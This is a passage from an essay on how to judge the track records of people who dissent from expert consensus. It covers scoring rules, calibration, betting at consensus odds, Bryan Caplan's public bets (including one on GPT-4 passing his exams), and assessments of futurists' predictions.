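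Deadlines can cause a similar bias. A claim that something will happen by 2040 can come true at any time before then but cannot fail until 2040. Suppose someone makes ten such claims, two come true by 2030, and the other eight eventually fail. In 2030 this person will have two wins and no losses. Counting only the claims whose deadlines have passed, including those that came true early, avoids this bias.

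Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, followed this rule when they studied forecasts on Metaculus. They compared events with a fixed date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as a president dissolving parliament. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1% of the others. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same people and adjusted for topic.

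The researchers attribute forecasters' tendency to overstate the chance of early events to impatience. Metaculus scores a forecast as soon as the event happens, so someone who correctly predicts an early event is rewarded sooner, while the penalty for being wrong comes later. This gives impatient forecasters a reason to exaggerate that chance. But the researchers could not observe what people believed, and some forecasters may honestly have expected things to change faster than they did.

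### Bold predictions that came true

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In their model, extreme outcomes are so rare that forecasters who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict them more often, so they are more likely to get one right.

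A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve around zero, and forecasters see a signal equal to the outcome plus noise that varies as much as the outcome does. The best forecast is then half the signal. A careful forecaster predicts that amount, while a rash one predicts the full signal. An outcome counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2% of the time.

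The rash forecaster predicts 64% of the extreme outcomes and the careful one only 6%, even though the rash forecaster's typical error is 41% larger. Anyone who judges them by how many extreme outcomes they predicted will therefore pick the worse forecaster. The ranking reverses when they are judged by how often their extreme predictions come true, which is 18% of the time for the rash forecaster and 61% for the careful one.

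Denrell and Fang tested their idea in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. In the experiments, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, according to the introduction to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a 2013 interview with Denrell. In the survey, the analyst who made the most correct extreme predictions (six) had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

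Denrell also describes the forecaster Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited an intuition he had after visiting a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An unsigned post on the finance blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also objected to the study's measure of successful extreme predictions, which counted a prediction as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The study found a correlation of 0.53 between this measure and average error. The post said this was to be expected, because people who often stray far from the average tend to have larger errors anyway.

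The objection is partly right. Making more extreme predictions tends to increase both the number of hits and the average error, so the correlation cannot show that a hit is a bad sign when the number of attempts is known. But listeners rarely know that number, and the study is a good reason not to judge people by their hits alone. A more serious problem is that the study covers only three years, which contain few separate movements in inflation and interest rates, so one analyst's six hits may have had a common cause. Rudolf Hauser, commenting on the same blog, added that someone who foresaw the collapse of 2008 for good reasons but too early would look wrong in quarterly forecasts for years.

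Denrell says in the interview that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. He limits this to fields such as trading and entrepreneurship, where luck has a large effect on results, unlike an Olympic sprint, which nobody wins by luck. He thinks Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, seems to be a good forecaster. Silver made many predictions at once, and most of them agreed with what others were saying.

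Even in noisy fields, a correct bold prediction can be good evidence of skill if a listener knows how many others the person has made. A win against a 95% consensus is much stronger evidence from someone who has disputed only one such consensus than from someone who has disputed twenty. The second person should expect about one win even if the experts' probabilities were exactly right.

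## Scoring dissent against the consensus

Even when the list of dissents is complete, counting wins gives the same credit to someone who thought the experts had a 30% chance of being wrong as to someone who was certain they were wrong. Scoring rules avoid this by scoring each forecast on both its stated probability and the outcome.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

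The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, so we can drop the minus sign and call it a penalty. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces the score to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good. Someone who says 80% has a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. If they say 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite. When MacKay's department switched to log scores, some players who put 100% on one outcome near the end of a tournament finished with a score of minus infinity.

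Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes *p* but says *q* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Counting correct calls is not strictly proper, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Someone who believes 60% would get the same score by saying 100%.

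The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. Suppose the experts say 1% and the true chance is 5%. Their error raises their expected Brier score by 0.04² = 0.0016, the same as saying 50% when the true chance is 54%. The log score penalises the first error about thirteen times as heavily as the second.

Average Brier scores can undervalue people who correctly warn about events that experts consider very unlikely. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are toss-ups and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups has an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups, averages about 0.10 and so looks better.

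### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts. His method sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that all the 20% forecasts are together, and then compares each group with what happened:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of events that happened. It depends only on the questions. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and the overall share *f*. It is high if a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its size.

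Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, of which 20 happen. Forecaster A says 20% for every event. Forecaster B says 60% for 25 of the events, of which 15 happen, and 6.7% for the other 75, of which 5 happen. Forecaster C says 90% for the same 25 events and agrees with B on the rest.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
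| A | 0.1600 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| B | 0.1600 | 0.0533 | 0 | 0.1067 |
| C | 0.1600 | 0.0533 | 0.0225 | 0.1292 |

B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 0.75 × (0.067 − 0.20)². C's calibration error is 0.25 × 0.30², and it comes entirely from the 25 questions where C forecast 90% but 60% came true.

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals electing a pope from among themselves. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others is less well calibrated, but their forecast is more useful. So a dissenter who can show only good calibration has not given anyone a reason to prefer their view to the experts'.

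C is overconfident but still beats A. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that the log score splits in a similar way, into one part that depends only on how a forecaster sorts the questions into groups and another that also depends on the probabilities given to those groups. A listener who has seen C's results can therefore change every "90%" to 60% and get B's forecasts. Relabelling can't do this for A, who put every question in one group. An overconfident person can be worth listening to about which questions deserve attention, even if nobody should use their stated probabilities.

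How much overconfidence a listener should tolerate depends partly on the scoring rule. C could say 100% on all 25 questions and still beat A on the Brier score (0.147 against 0.160, where lower is better). On the log score, C beats A at 90% but falls behind at about 96%, and at 100% the penalty is infinite. Correcting C's overconfidence also requires enough data. Fifteen correct out of 25 gives a 95% Wilson interval from 41% to 77%, which shows that C's 90% is too high but doesn't determine exactly what it should be.

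Murphy's method was designed for forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and works less well on a typical contrarian's list. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that when the topics are mixed, the base rate depends on which outcome of each question someone listed first. Suppose someone rewords 50 of A's 100 questions, including 10 that came true, so that "yes" now means the event does *not* happen. A's forecasts on those 50 become 80%. The overall share of yeses rises to 50% and uncertainty rises to 0.25. Resolution rises from zero to 0.09, even though A knows no more than before and A's Brier score is still 0.16.

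Merkle and Hartman's extension averages over the possible labellings, but they say it cannot immediately handle forecasters who choose when to forecast, as dissenters do. Raw scores have a related problem, since someone who picks easy questions will get a good score whatever their skill.

### Betting at the consensus odds

Comparing the dissenter with the consensus on the same questions deals with both problems. It also shows whether the dissenter adds anything to the consensus, which resolution alone can't show. If the experts had already given the same probabilities as B, B's forecasts would add nothing despite their excellent resolution.

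The relative log score of a dissent is the logarithm of the ratio of the dissenter's probability for the actual outcome to the consensus probability for it. The score is positive if the dissenter gave that outcome a higher probability than the consensus did. Adding up the scores over a whole record shows whether the dissenter is ahead.

The total can also be expressed in terms of money. If the experts give an event a 10% chance, a bookmaker who matches the consensus odds and takes no commission pays $10 on a winning $1 bet on "yes" and about $1.11 on a winning $1 bet on "no." A dissenter who believes the chance is 30% and divides their money accordingly puts 30 cents of every dollar on yes and 70 cents on no. Each dollar becomes 0.30 × $10 = $3 if the event happens and 0.70 × $1.11, or about 78 cents, if it doesn't. These are the ratios 30/10 and 70/90, and their logarithms are the relative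 scores.

Dividing money in proportion to one's probabilities is a form of Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 how to make a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. MacKay notes that the difference between the log scores of a Kelly bettor and the bookmaker is the logarithm of the factor by which the bettor's money has grown. Kelly betting is risky for people who overestimate their advantage, and many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

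Suppose the dissenter says 30% and the consensus 10% on ten separate questions, and the dissenter bets everything each time.

| Events that happen | Money multiplied by | Chance if 10% is right | Chance if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 38.7% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 19.4% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 4.65 | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 17.9 | 1.1% | 20.0% |

If three of the ten events happen, the dissenter more than quadruples their money. Critics could truthfully say that seven of the ten warnings were false alarms, but three in ten is the rate the dissenter predicted.

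The money column also equals the last column divided by the one before it, so the bettor's money is the likelihood ratio between the two sets of probabilities, which Bayes' rule also uses.

The result depends heavily on what the experts thought. If they had said 20% instead of 10%, the dissenter's money would have grown by a factor of only 1.3 after three events in ten happened. The choice of consensus matters less for comparing two dissenters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that changing the bookmaker's odds adds the same amount to every forecaster's log growth on a given outcome, so if both dissenters answered the same questions, the better one stays ahead whichever consensus is used.

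All of this requires stated probabilities, which many dissenters never give.

### When the running total counts as evidence

If the consensus probabilities are right, betting at the consensus odds is a fair game. The bettor may get lucky, but *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) stresses that they can't expect to make money, however they design their bets. Ville's inequality (1939) also limits how lucky they can get. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having $20.

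This turns the running total into a statistical test. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which uses the idea to judge models of nerve cell activity, gives the usual rule that a bettor can reject the bookmaker's probabilities at the 5% level if the money ever exceeds 20 times the starting stake.

The word "ever" makes the test useful for personal records. Ordinary significance tests assume that the number of questions was fixed in advance, but people tend to cite their record just after a good run. A person who runs an ordinary test after every dissent and stops at the first significant result will find one by luck far more than 5% of the time. Ville's limit applies to the whole sequence of dissents, so it holds no matter when the dissenter stops.

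The ten-dissent example falls well short of 20. If such events actually happen 30% of the time, the dissenter's money typically grows by 17% per question, so reaching 20 takes roughly twenty dissents. The threshold is also stricter for short records. With ten dissents at these odds, someone with no insight has only about a 1% chance of reaching 20 at any point, rather than the 5% the threshold allows. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap and derives lower thresholds that still keep false alarms within the chosen limit.

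The test works only if the dissenter stated each probability before the outcome was known and each bet was settled before the next was made. Wins with a common cause can easily break the second condition. Suppose that in 2006 the experts gave each of the four predictions about the housing crash a 20% chance and the dissenter gave each 50%. Someone who made all four bets on the same day would have to split their money four ways, and would end up with 2.5 times what they started with. Multiplying the four ratios of 2.5 gives 39, which seems to pass the test, but that return requires reinvesting the winnings from each bet in the next.

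The test doesn't correct for selection either. Among 1,000 bettors with no insight, as many as 50 might reach a score of 20 at some point, and a bettor who leaves out losses can reach any score.

Rejecting the experts' probabilities also doesn't quite show that the dissenter is better on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) puts an interval around the average difference between two forecasters' scores and updates it after every outcome. The interval stays valid however often anyone checks it, and the method doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. The paper demonstrates it on FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas bookmakers, who both forecast 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, whereas hardly any public dissenter will ever have a record of even 250 forecasts.

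### Bryan Caplan's winning bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has one of the best-known betting records of any public intellectual. In April 2016 he listed 22 public bets, of which he had won nine and lost none, with 13 still open (Caplan, 2016). He had won 20 out of 20 by January 2020 and 23 out of 23 by April 2023, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

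Caplan thinks a winning betting record shows skill. On Econlib (2020), he compared a betting record to a tennis ranking and repeated an earlier claim that someone who wins so consistently "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". Yudkowsky at least partly agreed. When commenters on Econlib (2017) questioned whether the number of wins was the right measure, he replied that Caplan "wins a lot of bets" and that this means something important.

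Most of the bets were at even odds. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of winning 20 in a row would have been less than one in a million. Scott Sumner, the economist whose views on Japan Yudkowsky had followed, discussed this figure on Econlib and called the record extraordinary, but said that he would have taken mostly the same positions and would have expected to win about 16. If a sensible bettor had an 80% chance on each bet, the chance of winning all 20 would be about 1 in 87, which is still impressive.

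The list shows why so many of the bets were favourable. Caplan told The Guardian that he is "almost always betting against drama", and about half of the 22 were bets that something dramatic would not happen. He bet that Ron Paul would not become president, that France, Germany and Italy would keep the euro until the end of 2010, that inflation would not reach 10%, that fewer than 300 people would die of Ebola in the United States, and that Europe would not have a major civil war. Four of the nine bets he had already won were of this kind. Three more were bets on a return to normal, two that unemployment would fall and one that the Republicans would win back part of the federal government.

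A few of the bets were at very uneven odds. He bet $200 to win $1 on Ron Paul, so that win is almost no evidence. He also bet $100 to win $3 that inflation would stay below 5%. But he bet only $1 to win $10 that unemployment would fall below 5% within twenty years, which it did in less than three. At the odds his opponent offered, that win is much stronger evidence than the other two together.

The odds in a bet come from an opponent, who may not share the experts' view. Someone who accepts even odds that the euro is about to break up may be far out of line with most economists. Beating that person shows that Caplan was right to bet against them, but not that he knew more than the economists. If informed observers would have given his side a 90% chance each time, he would have had a 9% chance of winning all 23 bets without knowing more than they did. At 95%, it would have been 31%.

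Betting that nothing unusual will happen also produces a record that looks safer than it is. Suppose the experts put the chance that nothing unusual will happen at 95%, and a dissenter puts it at 99%. Each win multiplies the dissenter's money by 99/95, so 23 wins in a row bring it to only about 2.6 times the original stake. A single loss then multiplies it by 1/5, leaving the dissenter with about half the original stake and a record of 23 wins and one loss.

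Richard Hanania, commenting on Sumner's post, objected that Caplan picks his opponents. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, treats choosing which bets to take as Caplan's skill. Both points seem right. Spotting overconfident claims is a kind of resolution, much like forecaster C's ability to pick out the right 25 questions. Caplan's record is serious evidence for anyone about to accept a bet with him, but much weaker evidence about disputes in which his opponents are the experts.

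A reader of the Columbia post noted that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. Even a complete list of settled bets would omit these refusals, which can matter a great deal. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper, and won. Fifteen years later, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, and he refused them all. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on Caplan's blog, three researchers later worked out that Simon would have won one of the 15 and lost 11, with three too uncertain to call. He would have won nearly all of the alternatives he preferred, such as bets on life expectancy and food supply. Simon argued that the bets he refused measured conditions that had little to do with human welfare, but accepting them would have made his record look very different.

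Refusing bets can also cost money. A reader of the 2016 list compared Caplan to a basketball player whose shooting percentage is so high that he must be passing up good shots. Someone trying to maximize winnings would accept even odds on anything they thought 60% likely, and would lose about two in five of those bets.

In 2008 Caplan bet that no European Union member with more than 10 million people would leave before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't do so until January 31, 2020, so he won by a month. Counting wins gives him full credit for this bet, although a slightly faster withdrawal would have made it a loss without changing what we could infer about his judgement.

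### The bets he is losing

In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics midterms, Caplan made a $500 bet at even odds with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI. Barnett bet that an AI would be able to get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's midterms by January 2029. Caplan argued from base rates in *AI Bet!*, writing that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver.

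About three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected about a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, but he refused to concede, giving himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He then reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had got the highest mark in the class on an exam for a new course, which made it unlikely that the model had simply memorised his answers. AI has improved so much since then that he has effectively lost the bet.

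One loss in 24 bets would hardly be surprising even if his 95% were accurate, so it doesn't show that base rates are a bad starting point. It does illustrate their limits, because someone who applies the same 95% to every new technology will, like forecaster A, have good calibration at best and no resolution. Before GPT-4 came out, a reader of *AI Bet!* had objected that such a person will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

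Caplan is losing another bet, which came much closer to dissenting from scientific consensus. In 2014 he bet the economist Yoram Bauman that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be at most 0.05°C higher than in 2000–2014, although the UN's climate panel had projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade. He risked $333.33 to win $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of being right to break even. Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) says that for Caplan to win, temperatures in the remaining four years would have to average about 1.24°C lower than in the previous eleven.

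How much this loss counts against him depends on how likely he thought he was to win, which a bet rarely reveals exactly. Accepting these odds shows only that he thought his chance was above 25%. If climate scientists would have given his side a 5% chance and he gave it 30%, the loss multiplies his money by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, but if he gave it 90%, the loss multiplies his money by about 0.1.

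Neither bet has to appear in his tally of settled bets until the end of the decade, so his record could stay perfect for years after both outcomes had become fairly clear. His two bets on the end of the world are even odder, because they can add wins to his record but nobody would be around to record a loss. In 2017 he bet Yudkowsky that humans would still be living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030, and Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colburn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Colburn $250 in advance and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists.

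## Scoring vague and unresolved predictions after the fact

Caplan's bets are easy to score because each one had written terms, a deadline and a stake. Most people who say they were right when the experts were wrong can point only to an old essay or interview in which they said something was coming. Years later, somebody has to decide what they claimed, how sure they sounded and whether it happened. Anyone who already knows the outcome can easily decide these questions in whatever way suits them.

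The best protection is to settle as much as possible before looking at the outcomes. A careful scorer collects every prediction from a defined body of text, fixes the wording and deadline of each one, and finds out what experts thought at the time. The scorer then assigns a probability to words such as "likely", has people who don't know who made the predictions judge the outcomes, and reports how much they disagree. The best-known attempts each do only part of this.

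### From an old text to a list of predictions

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work to study people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for predicting it correctly, as he explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for every prediction about technology. Choosing the texts in advance prevents picking only the essays that look good today, although this third may not be typical of the rest.

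The scorer also has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong tested the predictions about 2009 in futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, dividing them into 172 statements. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage would count only as a miss if it were scored as one prediction, but splitting it adds a hit. Grouping related predictions can be reasonable, as the housing crash example showed, but only if the scorer does it for hits as well as misses.

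How literally a scorer reads a prediction can matter even more. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge published nine predictions about computing. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu gave them 4.5 out of 9 as written, but between 7 and 8 if getting the direction right is enough.

Scoring a prediction by its original wording still requires reading the surrounding passage. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, even though the first satellite went up in 1957, because Heinlein seemed to mean travel for ordinary people. The passage imagines an elderly aunt living on the Moon.

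Most of the predictions Arb found had no date, so it usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This is crude, but it means the undated predictions can fail. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades*, which scored stock-market commentators, used a similar rule. Unless a commentator named a period, it treated a weekly column as being about the next week and a monthly one as being about the next month.

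Without a rule like this, an author can keep extending the deadline. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost the bet with Simon, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Luu notes that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s".

### What the experts thought and what the words meant

A correct prediction is a contrarian win only if the experts expected something else. CXO Advisory judged forecasts against the market's normal growth. Share prices usually rise about 4% in six months, so if a commentator was optimistic about the next six months and prices rose only 1%, CXO marked the call wrong. Otherwise, anyone who was always optimistic would have looked like a good forecaster.

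Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". The predictions rated 4 or 5 are the closest thing in its data to contrarian predictions. But the raters were guessing, decades later, how surprising each claim had been, and a claim that came true is easier to call prescient. This may be why Clarke seems to have done better on his difficult predictions (14 right, 10 wrong) than on his predictions overall (129 right, 148 wrong).

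It is safer to look up what people said at the time. *Experts shmexperts* (2020), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares dated tweets about COVID-19 by epidemiologists at Imperial College London with those of contrarians such as Robin Hanson. Hanson correctly predicted that the virus would spread widely. But according to the post, up to 13 February 2020 he offered nothing that a reader couldn't have learned from the experts, so this was not a contrarian win.

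Words such as "likely" are harder to interpret. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

That much freedom can produce a good record from nothing. Suppose a dissenter calls something a real possibility, the experts give it a 10% chance, and the experts are right. If the phrase means 60%, betting at the experts' odds multiplies the dissenter's money by 6 when the event happens and by 0.44 when it doesn't. If it means 20%, the figures are 2 and 0.89. With either meaning, the dissenter breaks even on average. But someone who claims to have meant 60% after every hit and 20% after every miss multiplies their money by an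 average of

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1.4

on each prediction, without knowing anything that the experts don't. To prevent this, the scorer can choose one probability for each phrase, use it throughout, and check whether a higher or lower figure would change the verdict.

Views of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, depend on this choice. A later study judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks being right 40–50% of the time about interesting questions is still useful, much as forecaster C's overconfident forecasts were.

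Arb marked as correct a passage saying that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu would have left it out because, with that wording, it could not have been wrong. Leaving out vague statements is sensible if the scorer does it before checking the outcomes. Afterwards, it is tempting to dismiss failed predictions as vague while counting equally vague ones that came true.

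### Who judges the outcome

Armstrong recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky founded. According to Armstrong's account, eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the 172 statements to rate on a five-point scale from true to false. The statements were in a different random order for each volunteer, so that those who gave up early would not all have rated the same ones.

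Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group from Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work, gave harsher ratings, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had assessed 147 of his own predictions and judged 127 of them (86%) correct.

Both groups knew whose predictions they were rating. An admirer might accept a prototype as enough to make a prediction about a technology correct, while a critic might require the technology to be widely sold. Judges who see only the statement and its date have less reason to be generous or harsh, although they may recognize who made a famous prediction.

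In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. About 12% of all ratings were "true" and about half were "false".

Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Luu considers the 12% figure meaningless because volunteers could skip statements, but 24 of the 34 rated every statement, so skipping can't have made much difference. The two results differ mostly because disagreement pulls averages towards the middle of the scale. This affects both ends, and only 32 of the averages, or 30%, rounded to "false".

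### Why the verdicts on futurists differ

Karnofsky concluded that the science-fiction writers' record looks fine, but Luu, who began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that all of them had done badly. The table shows how much the results vary, even for the same person. Arb's percentages leave out predictions it rated ambiguous or nearly right.

| Predictions | Scored by | Right |
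|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 52 | Arb | 44% |
| Clarke, 277 | Arb | 47% |
| Heinlein, 60 | Arb | 32% |
| Kurzweil, 172 about 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 42% |
| Kurzweil, 172 about 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% |
| Kurzweil, 147 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Kurzweil, 59 from Wikipedia | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |

Luu also leaves out ambiguous predictions, but counts nearly right ones as wrong. That difference explains only a small part of the gap. If everything Arb rated ambiguous or nearly right were counted as wrong, Asimov would still score 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%.

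The kinds of prediction Luu and Arb counted probably matter more. In many of the predictions on Luu's list, Kurzweil said that a particular device would be in use by a particular date, such as robotic legs that would let paraplegic people walk by 2010. The writers Arb scored were usually vaguer, and Arb sometimes gave them credit for saying that an existing trend would continue. By Luu's standards, many of Arb's hits would be misses or would not count at all.

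A hit rate is also hard to interpret without some idea of how bold the predictions were. Luu points out that Kurzweil's few hits were mostly dull, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would stop growth. Asimov's were more interesting. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Arb counted five right and one wrong among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology. But four more were ambiguous or near misses, and even if those are excluded, five out of six gives a 95% Wilson interval from 44% to 97%.

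Neither verdict shows whether these people knew better than the experts of their day. Arb counted 10 of Asimov's difficult predictions as right and 11 as wrong. That result is extraordinary if engineers at the time would have given each prediction a 10% chance, but ordinary if they would have said 50%.

Karnofsky argues that if casual predictions by novelists did this well, AI forecasts based on thousands of hours of research deserve serious attention. Luu replies that neither the research nor the stated probabilities add much when the result depends on a guessed number.

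### Late, pending and conditional predictions

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he listed how they defended forecasts that had failed. Some said they had almost been right, or had been wrong only about the timing. Others said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that they had made the right mistake. Experts whose forecasts had failed found these arguments more convincing than experts whose forecasts had succeeded did.

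The excuses are sometimes true, since some events do come very close to happening. But people tend to consider how close the outcome was only when they lose. Anyone who gives half credit for a near miss should also give only half credit for a narrow win, such as Caplan's bet on the European Union, which he won by a month.

The scorer can test the excuse about timing by comparing the dissenter's date with the experts' date. If a technology arrived in 2019, someone who expected it in 2009 was closer than experts who expected it in 2040, but further off than experts who expected it in 2020.

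An excuse for a missed deadline can also imply a new prediction. Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects.

A predicted date that keeps moving is a bad sign. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, Luu reports, he expected this by 2029, which was then 13 years away.

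Predictions that are not yet due can also mislead, as in the earlier example of claims about 2040. Waiting for their deadlines removes the bias towards people who predict early events, but it can leave few predictions to score. The futurist Jacque Fresco wrote mostly about the distant future, and Luu found no accurate predictions among the few that had come due. In the meantime, a listener can check whether expert opinion has moved towards the dissenter. This is weaker evidence than an outcome, since the experts may be moving in the wrong direction.

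Armstrong and Sotala classify conditional predictions about AI as a separate type. One of their examples is Hanson's prediction that if somebody builds a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. If the condition never comes about, it is fair to count the prediction as neither a win nor a loss, like a called-off bet. Yudkowsky's claim about Japan was also conditional, since it concerned what would happen if the bank created more money.

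Sometimes it isn't clear whether a prediction has a condition. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a prediction of commercial interplanetary travel, which hasn't happened. One reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology would be ready if somebody funded it. On that reading, the prediction may never resolve, because nobody has paid for such a trip.

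### Was the rationalist community early on COVID-19?

Some members of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing, say that the community recognised the danger of COVID-19 early. In that form, the claim has no fixed wording, no date and no consensus to compare it with.

In 2020, one LessWrong member counted posts to check whether the site had given early warning of the pandemic. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* lists six posts related to the virus up to 20 February, including one about washing hands. From about 27 February there were four or five a day. The member concluded that the site had lagged behind the stock market by about a week. Small dating errors matter when the gap is that short. The list dated the earliest thread 20 January, but a reader pointed out that it was from 28 January, and another reader put the start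 of the market's fall four days later than the member had.

Other readers objected that the number of posts doesn't show when people understood the danger or started to prepare. Someone working in an Australian emergency department said LessWrong had consistently predicted hospital management's behaviour two or three days in advance.

In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, Yarrow Bouchard compared the site with the rest of the world. The table shows some of the dates she found.

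| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | In a poll, 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | The *New York Times* reports that leading experts think a pandemic is likely |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tells Americans to prepare; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
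| 28 February | LessWrong carries its most prominent call to prepare |

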